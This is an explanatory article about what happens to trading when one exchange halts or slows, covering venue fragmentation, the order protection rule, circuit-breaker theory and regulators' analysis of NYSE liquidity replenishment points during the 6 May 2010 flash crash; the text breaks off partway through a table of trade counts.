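# Trading that moves to other venues when one exchange slows or halts

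## How the same share trades in several places, and what a halt stops

A trading halt interrupts the continuous buying and selling of a security, such as a company's shares. Exchanges and regulators call halts to give news time to spread, or to give buyers time to arrive in a falling market. Trading also halts when an exchange's systems fail. The same share often trades in several places at once, so when one of them halts, traders can send their orders to another that is still open, wait for the reopening, or drop the trade. If most of them go elsewhere, the halt may change little except where trading happens. AI companies and governments that consider pausing alone face a version of the same problem, and stock markets offer unusually detailed evidence on it because they time-stamp every trade.

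### Orders and liquidity

A trader sends an order to buy or sell to a venue, which is any place where a security can trade, whether an exchange, a privately run trading system or a dealer. A limit order states the worst price the trader will accept. A market order states no price and executes at the best one available. A stop-loss market order becomes a market order to sell once the share falls to a chosen level. It normally limits the owner's loss, but if buyers are scarce at that moment, it can execute at a price far below that level.

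Limit orders that find no match wait in the venue's order book. The highest price among the waiting buyers is the best bid, and the lowest price among the waiting sellers is the best offer. The gap between the two is the spread, which is the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it. Depth is the number of shares waiting at or near those prices. Liquidity consists of these waiting orders. When there are many, others can trade immediately without moving the price much.

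Market makers, professional traders who bid and offer at the same time, supply much of this liquidity, but their commitment to doing so can be weak. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the rules in force during that day's "flash crash". It was written by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. Exchanges generally required registered market makers to keep quoting but did not dictate the price. A market maker who did not want to buy in a falling market could bid one cent for the share, a "stub quote", and still comply.

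### One share, many venues

In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1% of the trading in the shares listed on it. By October 2009 it handled 25.1%, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The rest had spread across four kinds of venue, whose shares of all US trading volume the SEC estimated for September 2009:

| Kind of venue | What it does | Share of volume |
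|---|---|---|
| Registered exchanges | Display quotes to the public and file their rules with the SEC | 63.8% |
| Electronic communications networks | Run private systems but put their best orders into the public data | 10.8% |
| Dark pools (about 32) | Match orders privately without displaying them | 7.9% |
| Broker-dealers (more than 200) | Fill orders internally, often from their own holdings | 17.5% |

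The largest exchange, Nasdaq, had 19.4%. Trading has since spread out further. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) reports 17 operating exchanges for these shares, up from eight in 2005, when Nasdaq was not yet formally an exchange. Since the end of 2024, venues other than exchanges have regularly handled more than half of all volume.

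Researchers often use "main market" for the venue where most trading in a security happens and whose price others follow, and "alternative venues" for the smaller ones. The NYSE was a main market only loosely in 2010, when it handled a quarter of the volume in its own listings.

Public data feeds and brokers' software link the venues. The feeds combine the best quotes from all exchanges into a national best bid and offer. Brokers, who have a legal duty to get customers the most favourable terms reasonably available, use "smart" routers to monitor many venues and select where to send each order. Brokers also split large orders into small pieces and send them out over time.

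An example from the CFTC and SEC staffs shows a router at work. A customer wants to sell a large block of shares at $9.97 or better, and four venues display these bids:

| Venue | Bids |
|---|---|
| A | 500 shares at $10.00, 1,500 at $9.99, 5,000 at $9.97 |
| B | 2,000 at $9.99 |
| C | 400 at $9.98 |
| D | 200 at $9.97 |

The broker sends three orders at once: 7,000 shares to A, 2,000 to B and 400 to C. The customer sells all 9,400 shares immediately. Now suppose venue A halts, and the table lists every bid at these prices. The router can still find B, C and D automatically, but they will take only 2,600 shares between them. The other 6,800 must sell for less than $9.97 or wait, because the router cannot move the buyers who were waiting at A.

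### The order protection rule

Rule 611, a US regulation that the SEC adopted in 2005, also affects where an order may trade. It is meant to prevent "trade-throughs", which are trades at a price worse than one that another venue displays and will honour automatically. *Order protection rule*, the rule's text in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires all venues, including dark pools and dealers, to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent such trades.

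The protection covers only the best bid and best offer on each exchange, so the 5,000 shares at $9.97 in venue A's book would have none. The rule does not require a venue without the best price to pass an order on. The venue can also match that price, or cancel the order and send it back. The rule worked this way in May 2010 and was still in force in August 2026, although the SEC proposed in June 2026 to rescind it. Lyudvig (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that changes could come in early 2027.

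An exchange that slows down can lose protection for its quotes in two ways. One is that its quotes no longer count as automated, which the rule requires for protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a displayed quote is automated only if the venue executes incoming orders against it immediately and automatically, up to its full size. An exchange that cannot do this must flag its quotes as slow, and other venues may then trade at worse prices as if those quotes were absent. Slow quotes are not among the rule's nine exceptions because they never qualify for protection.

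Before 2005 the rules protected the manual quotes of exchanges with trading floors, and an order might spend 10 to 20 seconds trying to reach one while another venue could trade immediately at a slightly worse price. A slowdown on the dominant exchange therefore tended to hold orders there. Under Rule 611, traders can send their orders elsewhere when that exchange slows, or wait if they prefer.

The other route is self-help, the first of the listed exceptions, which lets a venue stop honouring the quotes of another whose systems are failing or badly delayed. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 611 and Rule 610* (2008) sets out the conditions. Repeated failure to answer orders within one second is enough. The venue that invokes self-help must notify the other immediately, which it can do by e-mail, and must check that the fault does not lie in its own systems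 or connections. Each venue decides for itself, so a struggling exchange can lose orders from some rivals while still receiving them from others. If the exchange promptly flags its own quotes, other venues do not need to use self-help.

A fault in the public data feed has a wider effect, because Rule 611 protects only quotes that the feed carries. The rule stops applying to the affected shares on every venue until the feed recovers.

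### Which venues a halt binds

Some halts, called coordinated halts, apply on every venue at the same time. In the United States, the exchange that lists a share can declare a regulatory halt, typically because the company is about to release important news, and all other venues must then stop trading the share. Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares on every venue after a very large fall in a stock index. During a coordinated halt, traders cannot move to another venue to trade the share, though they may still find a substitute for it.

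A volatility halt can instead apply to a single exchange. The NYSE's version in 2010 was the liquidity replenishment point (LRP), a price band around recent trades. If the last sale was at $20 and the band was 40 cents, an order that would execute at $19.60 or below switched the share from automatic to slower manual trading. A designated market maker then looked for more buyers and set a price at which automatic trading could resume. This often took a fraction of a second, but in a volatile market it could take a minute or more, and the share could hit a new band straight afterwards. The switch happened even if the NYSE's own book held further bids just below the band, and a seller in a hurry could not reach them. Other venues kept trading throughout.

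Technical failures also usually affect only one venue, but their start and end are less clear. An exchange can stop completely, respond slowly, or fail for some shares while the rest trade normally. Rival exchanges notice missing replies before they know the cause. A broker who gets no reply to an order may not know whether it has executed, so sending the same order elsewhere risks trading twice.

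### Futures and funds

Traders who cannot trade a share may be able to trade a linked instrument, which is something whose value follows the share's. One example is a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell at a later date at a price fixed now. Stock index futures settle in cash against the value of an index. The E-mini S&P 500, the most heavily traded US stock index futures contract in 2010, was worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 with the index at 1,100. Unlike a share, each futures contract trades on only one exchange, which for the E-mini is the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

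Arbitrage, which means buying the cheaper of two equivalent things and selling the dearer, ties the future to the shares. A buyer of the future keeps cash that would otherwise have gone on shares, and so earns interest, but misses the dividends. The fair price is therefore roughly

index × (1 + (interest rate − dividend rate) × time to expiry).

If an index is at 1,100, interest is 1% a year, dividends are 2% a year and a future on the index has three months to run, the future's fair price is 1,097.25. If it trades at 1,090, an arbitrageur buys it and sells the shares in the index. At expiry the future settles at the index value, whatever that is, and the arbitrageur keeps the 7.25-point gap, or $362.50 a contract, less trading costs. This trading pushes the future up and the shares down until the gap no longer covers trading costs. Heavy selling of futures in Chicago can therefore lower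 share prices in New York within moments.

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of securities and issues its own shares, which trade on many venues like any company's. Certain large firms can exchange big blocks of fund shares, for example 50,000, for the underlying basket, or the reverse. When the fund trades below the value of its basket, these firms buy fund shares and exchange them for the more valuable securities. When it trades above that value, they deliver the basket and sell the new fund shares they receive.

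How much trading a halt stops depends on which instruments it covers as well as which venues. A pause in Chicago stops all trading in the E-mini, because no other exchange lists it, but the shares in the index may keep trading. A coordinated halt in one share can leave a fund or future that contains it open. Arbitrage requires trading in both instruments, so when one stops, their prices can drift apart.

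### Migration, withdrawal and the leakage rate

When a venue halts, activity may move to other venues (migration) or stop everywhere because traders wait or leave (withdrawal). The same halt can cause both, and different traders may account for each. For example, a router may redirect a customer's market order to another venue while a market maker there cancels its bids.

The leakage rate is the increase in trading at other venues divided by the trading lost where the halt applies. If a venue loses 100 units of trading and the others gain 60, the rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6, and total trading falls by 40. Climate economists use a similar measure for emissions that rise abroad when one country cuts its own.

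A rate of 1 means that the other venues gained all the trading the halted one lost, and a rate of 0 means that they traded as much as they would have without the halt. A negative rate means that trading fell there too. If the halted venue loses 100 units and the others lose 30, the rate is −0.3 and the whole market has lost 130. The rate reflects only the net change, so a gain of 60 units at the other venues might mean that 60 units migrated, or that 80 migrated while traders already there withdrew 20.

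The halted venue's loss and the other venues' gain are both measured against what would have happened without the halt, which nobody observes. Suppose the halted venue traded 100 units in the ten minutes before it stopped, and the others traded 150. During a ten-minute halt, the others trade 210. A before-and-after comparison gives a rate of 0.6, because the others gained 60 units and the halted venue lost 100. But if the halt followed bad news that would have raised trading everywhere by 40%, the others would have reached 210 without it, and the true rate is zero. This error is a particular risk with volatility halts because they occur when trading is unusually heavy. Researchers can compare the share with itself on other days, but those days lack the news. They can also compare it with similar shares that kept trading, but traders shut out of the halted share may have switched to those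 shares.

Volume can move to other venues with little harm. With venue A closed in the earlier example, a customer selling 400 shares gets $9.99 at B instead of $10.00 at A, so the whole order migrates, costing the customer $4. Harm can also occur when little volume moves. A market order to sell 3,000 shares uses up the bids for 2,600 shares at B, C and D, and its last 400 shares execute at whatever lower bids remain, possibly a stub quote of one cent. Those 3,000 shares may be a tiny fraction of A's normal volume, so the leakage rate stays near zero, but the price of the last trade can set off stop-loss orders across the market.

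In 2010, some exchanges had a partial guard against market orders executing far from the national best quote. BATS, for example, cancelled any part of a market order that would execute more than 50 cents or 5%, whichever was greater, away from that quote as it stood when the order arrived. But the national quote left out the NYSE's slow quotes, so when the NYSE slowed, the limit was based on prices at the remaining venues, which could already have fallen.

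## What theory says traders will do when one market halts

When one market halts, some economists expect traders to move to whichever market is open, while others expect them to wait, because the open market depends on the closed one for its prices and much of its liquidity. Supporters of the migration view often cite *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994), although that paper is mainly about what traders do before a halt.

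### Trading early

In Subrahmanyam's model, traders know that a halt may come. They prefer to spread a large sale over time, because selling it all at once pushes the price down. But they cannot sell during a halt, so the risk of one leads them to sell earlier. This early selling can make prices more volatile and deepen the fall that the halt was meant to limit. Researchers call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt.

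A simple example, separate from Subrahmanyam's own model, shows the incentive to sell early. Suppose a seller has 10,000 shares to sell in two rounds, and every 1,000 shares sold in a round lower the price of all the shares sold in that round by one cent. Without a halt, the cheapest plan is to sell 5,000 shares in each round, at a total cost of $500. If there is an even chance of a halt before the second round, and a halt would cost the seller 20 cents for each unsold share, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to sell 6,667 shares in the first round. If no halt occurs, the sale then costs about $556 instead of $500. The extra early selling also moves the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which gives other sellers a reason to sell sooner.

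Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Lucy Ackert reviewed it in *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, written for the UK Government Office for Science. In her laboratory experiment with two colleagues, trading sped up when a halt was near, but prices strayed no further from their expected values. The studies of real markets she cites found support for the effect in Taiwan and Egypt, no effect in Spanish shares or Japanese index futures, and a calming effect in US Treasury bond futures. The effect also requires warning, because traders cannot rush to beat a halt they do not expect, as Subrahmanyam (2012) pointed out in *Harmonized circuit breakers*.

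Some traders may try to avoid triggering the halt. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, considered traders with private information who place smaller orders because they expect a large one to trigger a halt. Market makers then face more informed trading among small orders and widen the spread on them, which raises costs for the small investors the halt was meant to protect. Making the trigger partly random reduces the problem.

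### What the two-market model supports

Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper also considers a main market, which it calls "dominant", and a less liquid alternative, which it calls the "satellite". Traders still switch from the main market to the alternative one, and because the halt stops trading in both, they must do so before it begins. Volatility and liquidity both fall on the main market and rise on the alternative one.

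The most likely reason traders switch to a market that will also close is that the trigger depends on the main market's price, so a sale on the alternative market does less to set it off. This fits Subrahmanyam's argument in *Stock market circuit breakers* (2012) that if price moves in one market trigger the halt, investors will take their trades to substitute markets, and volatility will follow.

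Later summaries of the model describe a different result. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) cites the model as showing that traders switch to other markets when the main market halts. Ackert wrote in her review for the Government Office for Science that a halt in the more liquid of two markets raises volatility and lowers liquidity. Neither summary mentions that the model's halt covers both markets, and Ackert's omits that the two markets change in opposite directions.

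The model supports the claim that an expected halt can move trading to another market beforehand, even if the halt will close that market too. It does not show that traders move to an open market while the main one is closed, although it is commonly read that way. Clapham and colleagues found that trading on alternative venues dropped off during German volatility halts, which contradicts the common reading more than the model itself. A direct test of the model would look at trading in the minutes before a halt.

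Subrahmanyam predicts that traders will move elsewhere during a halt on one exchange. In *Harmonized circuit breakers* he wrote that volume is "sure to migrate off-exchange". Institutions would turn to dark pools, and trading programs would search the venues that remain open. In *Stock market circuit breakers* he added that some trading may move to related companies in the same industry. He also acknowledged that no experiment had yet tested whether an approaching halt in one market drives volume to another.

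### Shares and futures

Morris (1990) argued in *Coordinating circuit breakers in stock and futures markets* that the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange should halt together. Morris did not use a mathematical model. As Clapham and colleagues summarize the argument, halts work only if they start at the same time in both markets. Otherwise, traders who need liquidity will seek it in the market that is still open, and prices there will become more volatile.

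When shares halt, a pension fund that wants to reduce its risk may sell index futures instead. Arbitrageurs would usually buy futures that became cheap, but they cannot sell the halted shares to offset the purchase. The futures market therefore loses some of its usual buyers just as more sellers arrive, and prices could fall sharply even if total futures volume barely changed.

An exchange may overlook effects on other markets when it designs a halt. Moser (1990), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued that designers of circuit breakers consider the uses of a system that they anticipate and omit the value of other uses. Those other uses could include trading in one market to offset risks in another. After the 1987 stock market crash, a US presidential working group called coordination across all share-related markets vital, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit breakers*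 (1998).

### Reasons to wait

Traders prefer busy markets because trading there is cheaper. In Pagano's (1989) model, as Clapham and colleagues describe it, two venues cannot coexist stably because every order goes to the more liquid one. Real venues do coexist, partly because software links them, but the same preference can keep traders waiting during a halt. Many exchanges reopen with an auction that collects orders and executes them together at one price. If sellers expect most buyers to be at the auction, and buyers expect the same of sellers, both have good reason to wait for it instead of trading on the venues that are still open.

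A seller might also get a better price by waiting for the market to reopen than by trading elsewhere during the halt. In a model by Greenwald and Stein (1991), described in Ackert's review, buyers stay away from a turbulent market because they do not know what price they will get. A pause can encourage them to submit orders.

Dealers have their own reason for caution, since the person selling to them may know something they do not. Chowdhry and Nanda (1991), in *Multimarket Trading and Market Liquidity*, modelled a security that trades in several markets at once. One trader has private information about its value. Small traders without such information each use a single market, while a large one splits its order among them. Market makers see only the net orders in their own market, meaning purchases minus sales, and cannot tell who sent them. They therefore raise the price when net orders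 are positive and lower it when they are negative:

price change = λ × net orders

A high λ means that each order moves the price a lot, so the market is illiquid. Competition brings λ to the level at which market makers break even:

λ = (V ÷ 2u) × U ÷ √(U² + D²)

V is the typical size of the private news, u is the typical net order from small traders in that market, U is the sum of u across all markets, and D is the typical order of the large trader. "Typical" means one standard deviation. A higher u lowers λ, because an order is less likely to reflect private news when more uninformed people are trading. Small traders who can choose their market all go to the one with the most small traders who can't choose, which makes trading there even cheaper. The authors call this pattern "winner takes most".

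The model has no halts, but its formula gives an idea of what one might do. Suppose u is 3 in the main market and 1 in the alternative market, and D is 3. Before the halt, λ is 0.13V in the main market and 0.40V in the alternative one. Now the main market closes and its small traders wait. The large trader's choice has a big effect on the alternative market:

| Large trader's choice | λ in the alternative market |
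|---|---|
| Sends the whole order there | 0.16V |
| Waits for the reopening | 0.50V |

The alternative market becomes almost as liquid as the main market was if the large trader moves there, but trading there costs nearly four times as much if the large trader waits. Either choice can reinforce itself, because it changes how attractive the alternative market is to others. If the halt follows news that doubles V, the cost of trading there doubles in both cases.

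Informed traders have the strongest reason to move to another venue during a halt, since their information may be public by the time the main market reopens. Market makers at the other venue know this and may suspect that any order arriving during the halt comes from an informed trader. If they widen their spreads in response, they drive away the uninformed traders whose orders would have made trading less risky for the market makers.

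Market makers on alternative venues also depend on the main market. They use its price to guide their own quotes, and they can sell shares there that they bought elsewhere. Clapham and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders, who use fast computers to trade across venues, lose both during a halt. A firm that buys 500 shares during the halt may have to hold them until the reopening without knowing what they are worth. It can offer a lower price, buy fewer shares or stop quoting. Dark pools may not help, because many of them base their prices on quotes from displayed markets.

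### An illustration: selling 10,000 shares

Suppose a share last traded at $50.00 before its main market halted, and the halt should last five minutes. A seller with 10,000 shares can wait for the reopening auction or sell now on an alternative venue.

The spread on the alternative venue is 20 cents, so the best bid is $49.90. That spread is 0.4% of the price, which is about the average Clapham and colleagues measured on alternative venues during German halts and roughly four times the usual level. Suppose each one-cent fall in price below $49.90 brings in bids for another 200 shares. Selling all 10,000 shares then pushes the price down another 50 cents, so the average share sells for 25 cents less than the best bid. Moving costs 10 + 25 = 35 cents a share, or $3,500 in total.

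Waiting costs five cents a share in the auction, plus whatever the seller would pay to avoid the delay. Three sellers differ in their urgency:

- A pension fund would pay 1 cent a share to avoid each minute's delay, so waiting costs it 10 cents.
- A fund manager with a deadline would pay 4 cents a minute, so waiting costs 25 cents.
- A trader whose broker is demanding cash immediately would pay 10 cents a minute, so waiting costs 55 cents.

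Here is what each would do at different depths if they had to sell all their shares in one place:

| Shares wanted per cent of price | Cost of moving, per share | Pension fund | Fund manager | Trader needing cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 cents | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 200 | 35 cents | Waits | Waits | Moves |
| 500 | 20 cents | Waits | Moves | Moves |
| 1,000 | 15 cents | Waits | Moves | Moves |

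At a depth of 200 shares per cent, moving becomes cheaper than waiting when urgency reaches 6 cents a minute. For the fund manager, moving becomes cheaper when depth reaches about 333 shares per cent. In a longer halt of ten minutes, waiting costs the manager 45 cents, so moving is cheaper even at a depth of 200.

In practice, sellers can split their orders. At a depth of 200, the fund manager does best to sell 3,000 shares on the alternative venue, where the first shares fetch good prices, and keep 7,000 for the auction. Selling those 3,000 shares would push the best bid down from $49.90 to $49.75. The trader who needs cash does best to sell 9,000 and keep 1,000. In most halts, therefore, some orders should move to the other venue and others should wait for the auction, even among sellers with similar needs.

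Small orders may leave a halted market more readily than large ones, because moving them costs less per share. Someone selling 400 shares at a depth of 200 would pay 11 cents a share to move, less than a third of what a seller of 10,000 shares would pay.

### Conditions that favour migration

According to these arguments, five conditions make migration more likely. A strong condition can partly offset a weak one, as when a seller who urgently needs to trade accepts a thin market.

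- Traders have a close substitute. The same share on another venue is nearly perfect. An index future may suit a fund that wants to reduce its exposure to the whole market, but it is a poor replacement for one company's shares.
- Waiting is costly. Long halts and halts with no announced end raise the cost. So does the fear that others will sell first, which can cause the market equivalent of a bank run, as Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) describe in *Circuit breakers and market runs*.
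- Traders can switch quickly. A broker whose software already connects to other venues can redirect an order almost immediately. Someone who must first open an account or get approval may still be waiting when the main market reopens.
- The open venue has spare capacity. Its computers must handle the extra orders, and it also needs buyers with enough money to hold more shares until the main market returns.
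- The open venue has an independent price. This is more likely if it already handles much of the trading, or if a related future is still trading and gives market makers a guide.

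## What the records of 6 May 2010 show about orders leaving the New York Stock Exchange

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in more than 1,000 securities within half an hour, while other venues kept trading them automatically. Orders could easily move to those venues, which offered the same shares and which routers could reach almost instantly. Some people in the industry soon argued that the slowdowns had deepened that day's crash because sellers who would not wait for the NYSE had gone to venues with too few buyers. US regulators spent the summer testing this argument against order records and interviews with traders.

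### The crash

Share prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis, and by 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost 1.5%. Buyers of E-mini S&P 500 futures were also leaving the Chicago market. Drawing on his work for the SEC's investigation, Berman (2010) reported in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that bids covered about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later.

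| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large investor starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:37 | Nasdaq stops routing orders to NYSE Arca, the NYSE's all-electronic sister exchange |
| 2:40 | Futures and share prices begin to fall very fast |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's system pauses the E-mini for five seconds, and its price then starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | The main share indices reach their lows, with the Dow at 9,873 |
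| 2:47:54 | Accenture, an NYSE-listed consulting company, trades at one cent |
| 2:50 | The Dow is back at 10,232 |
| 2:57:08 | Sotheby's, an NYSE-listed auction house, trades at almost $100,000 a share |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes at 10,520, down 3.2% on the day |

The program that sold the 75,000 contracts had no limit on price or time, and it sold faster than long-term buyers arrived. The whole market fell about 5% in five minutes. Then, while futures were already recovering, buyers disappeared from hundreds of individual shares and funds. Berman reported that this shortage followed the one in futures.

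Most securities had moderate losses. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that 86% of them always traded less than 10% away from their 2:40 price. About 200 of the rest traded at almost nothing. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies on the NYSE, began to fall steeply at about 2:44. It dropped from more than $60 to $39.37 in three and a half minutes and was back above $60 about a minute later.

The trouble on 6 May 2010 started in a futures contract in Chicago. The NYSE's slowdowns applied only to shares on the NYSE, so they could not have directly drawn buyers away from that contract, but they could have worsened the later collapse in individual shares.

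### Stub quotes and cancelled trades

The best bid for Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Within a single second, some of its shares sold for one cent and others for more than $30. The one-cent bids were market makers' stub quotes. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted 7,416 trades at less than five cents. Short sales, in which the seller borrows the shares rather than owning them, made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% over the next five minutes.

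The exchanges decided that evening which trades to cancel. The Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), the record of a hearing two weeks later, includes Nasdaq's account of the decision. Nasdaq started a conference call among the exchanges at 3:16, and after long discussion they agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices more than 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The usual threshold for errors in one or a few securities was 10% to 20%.

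In all, the venues cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The shares in those trades were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations arbitrary and a bailout for people who had chosen to use market orders. Terrence Duffy, chairman of the company that runs the Chicago futures exchange, pointed out that a trader who bought shares and quickly resold them might go home unaware that the exchange had cancelled the purchase and left the trader owing shares.

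Investigators used the 326 securities that crossed the 60% threshold as a measure of where the damage occurred, so the measure leaves out smaller falls such as Procter & Gamble's 36%.

### How a liquidity replenishment point worked

The NYSE slowed trading with liquidity replenishment points (LRPs), price bands that switched a share to manual trading. The bands were generally 1% to 5% of the share's price. During an LRP, the NYSE still displayed its quote and accepted new orders, but it flagged the quote as "non-firm", so other venues could ignore it. They could also keep sending orders to the NYSE and wait.

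Ignoring the NYSE's quote could leave sellers with far worse prices. Suppose a liquidity replenishment point (LRP) has stopped automatic trading in a share at $39.20, and the NYSE holds bids for 10,000 shares at $39.10. The other venues have bids for 600 shares at $39.15 and 400 at $38.50, and below those only a stub quote of one cent. A router bypasses the NYSE with a market order to sell 1,000 shares, and the order uses up both bids above the stub quote. The next market order, for 100 shares, also bypasses the NYSE and executes at one cent, although buyers there were offering $39.10.

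On a typical day the NYSE had 100 to 200 LRPs, lasting seconds at most, according to its chief operating officer, Larry Leibowitz. Very few securities had one that lasted more than a second. Between 2:30 and 3:00 on a normal afternoon there were 20 to 30, but on 6 May there were more than 1,000. The number began to rise between 1:00 and 1:30, well before the crash, and there were more than 200 between 2:00 and 2:30. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought this might mean that bids at the NYSE were already thinning out. If so, the LRPs were at first a symptom of the shortage of buyers, though they may have affected it later.

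### The argument between the exchanges

In May the two staffs presented both sides of the dispute over LRPs without endorsing either. One side said LRPs had reduced liquidity because orders went to other venues instead of waiting. The other said they had given buyers time to arrive and absorb some of the selling. The Senate Banking Committee hearing showed who held each view.

Eric Noll, who ran Nasdaq's US trading business, argued that LRPs signaled to other markets that the NYSE was in difficulty. The rules then allowed those markets to trade elsewhere, and he testified that this "is exactly what happened". Nasdaq routed around the NYSE, and so did NYSE Arca, which had the same owner as the NYSE. Duffy made the argument more generally, telling the senators that with 50 or 60 places to trade, an order that finds no buyers at one will move to the others within microseconds.

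Leibowitz defended the LRPs. He denied that they halted trading, since the NYSE kept accepting orders, and testified that many participants kept sending them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 the NYSE's share of trading was five percentage points higher than usual for that time of day. The exchange cancelled no trades. He added that securities listed on other exchanges had suffered far larger falls and far more erroneous trades.

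Yet Leibowitz did not deny that orders had gone around the NYSE, and in his written testimony he complained that other venues bypassed its slow quotes by default. He accepted that most of the benefit of LRPs had gone to orders on the NYSE itself, and wrote that the mechanism was "only truly effective if observed by other trading venues". He and Noll agreed on much of what had happened but disagreed about who was at fault. Both had a commercial interest in the answer, because Nasdaq competed with the NYSE for the same orders and the NYSE had long advertised LRPs to companies and investors. The NYSE called them "a key selling point" in a later regulatory filing, quoted in WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* when the exchange was about to give them up.

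The lack of cancelled trades at the NYSE is weak evidence for Leibowitz's side, because we would expect it under either account. If sellers bypassed the NYSE and ran into stub quotes, the trades at absurd prices would have happened on other venues, even in NYSE-listed shares such as Accenture. Nasdaq accounted for 59% of all cancelled trades and NYSE Arca for 24%.

His comparison with securities listed elsewhere looks stronger, since LRPs could not directly affect a security that did not trade on the NYSE. More than 80% of the 326 securities with cancelled trades were in that position. But the figures that the CFTC and SEC staffs published for each listing exchange show that one group accounts for nearly all of the difference:

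| Listing exchange | Securities | With cancelled trades | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 3,277 | 56 | 1.7% |
| Nasdaq | 2,946 | 42 | 1.4% |
| NYSE Arca | 1,088 | 225 | 20.7% |
| Amex | 567 | 3 | 0.5% |

NYSE Arca listed almost all exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which made up 227 of the 326 securities. Excluding Arca's listings, NYSE-listed securities did slightly worse than Nasdaq-listed ones, which had no LRPs. The gap is small enough to be chance. It gives no support to the claim that LRPs protected NYSE-listed companies from extreme trades on other venues, and little to the claim that they did great harm. The comparison is rough because NYSE companies tend to be larger and fewer large companies hit extreme lows that day, so one might have expected the NYSE's proportion to be clearly lower than Nasdaq's.

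### Testing whether buyers were stuck at the NYSE

The CFTC and SEC staffs published their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They examined 180 liquidity replenishment points (LRPs) of ten seconds or more in 42 stocks to find out whether sellers on other venues had missed buyers waiting at the NYSE.

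In 83 of the 180 cases, the share traded elsewhere while the NYSE had liquidity. In the other 97, either the share did not trade elsewhere or the NYSE had nothing to offer sellers, so they lost little by bypassing it. Even among the 83, the NYSE usually had too few orders to absorb much of the selling, and the staffs found only 19 cases, in 12 stocks, where it might have done so. They concluded that LRPs did not cause the broad shortage of buyers.

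That conclusion is well supported, because the shortage began in futures and was worst in funds that did not trade on the NYSE. The test is less reassuring about individual shares. The 19 cases make up 11% of the LRPs examined, but they involve 12 stocks, or 29% of the stocks examined. For each of those 12, bypassing the NYSE may have made the fall worse at least once.

The ten-second minimum could also have excluded LRPs that lasted long enough for a share to collapse on other venues, since Accenture fell from $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Berman acknowledged a similar limit in the wider analysis of share trading. The staff generally grouped the data by minute, so they may have missed events that began and ended within a minute. He considered this grouping good enough for measuring liquidity, which it probably was for the market as a whole.

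Another difficulty is that a count of waiting orders cannot separate the effects of an earlier bypass from those of the LRP itself. The selling in each share depended partly on what had happened moments before. If orders bypassed a bid at the NYSE and the price dropped on another venue as a result, that drop could set off stop-loss orders and bring in more sellers. By the next LRP, the selling might look too heavy for the NYSE's buyers to absorb, partly because of the earlier bypass. On the other hand, some of the NYSE's bids may have been there only because the LRP gave buyers time to place them, as the mechanism's defenders argued.

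### What traders told the investigators

From June to mid-August, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed market makers, brokers, fund managers and exchanges, holding up to three or four interviews a day. Berman recounted that traders spoke of prices moving too fast and of reaching their own limits on risk and losses, where the staff had expected to hear a lot about LRPs and self-help. Many traders did not know whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade safely on wrong data, and were not sure they wanted to trade even if the data were right.

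The traders said that liquidity replenishment points (LRPs) had not caused them routing problems or stopped them from trading, but they had noticed the number of LRPs and took it as a sign of extreme volatility. A slowdown at one venue can therefore affect others even when no orders move between them. A market maker on Nasdaq who sees trading in hundreds of stocks slow on the NYSE may bid less or stop bidding, and counting orders that bypassed the NYSE would not detect this. The size of the effect is unclear because the same traders could see prices falling and had other reasons to be afraid.

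These interviews deserve some weight because the traders generally did not blame an exchange's rules, even though that would have been more comfortable than admitting that they had stopped buying. But they were professionals with their own routers and direct data from each exchange. A small investor with a stop-loss order depended on a broker's choice of route and may have fared differently.

Trading in Procter & Gamble shows how far buyers had retreated. Almost 500,000 of its shares traded in the minute it hit its low. A minute earlier it was already down 23%, and Berman wondered why the entire market could not find $25 million to buy it at that discount. Seventeen high-frequency trading firms also pulled back. They accounted for 40% to 50% of the day's dollar volume, much as on other days, but their activity dropped considerably after 2:45. Withdrawal on this scale would have left sellers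 short of buyers wherever their orders were routed.

### Why the NYSE's share of trading rose

If LRPs had driven large amounts of trading away, the NYSE's share should have fallen during the crash. It rose. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted trades in all securities in the 20 minutes before 2:40 and the 20 minutes after it:

| Venue | Trades, 2:20 to 2:40 | Trades, 2:40 to 3:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
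| NYSE | 667,368 (11.7%) | 1,039,233 (14.6%) | +56% |
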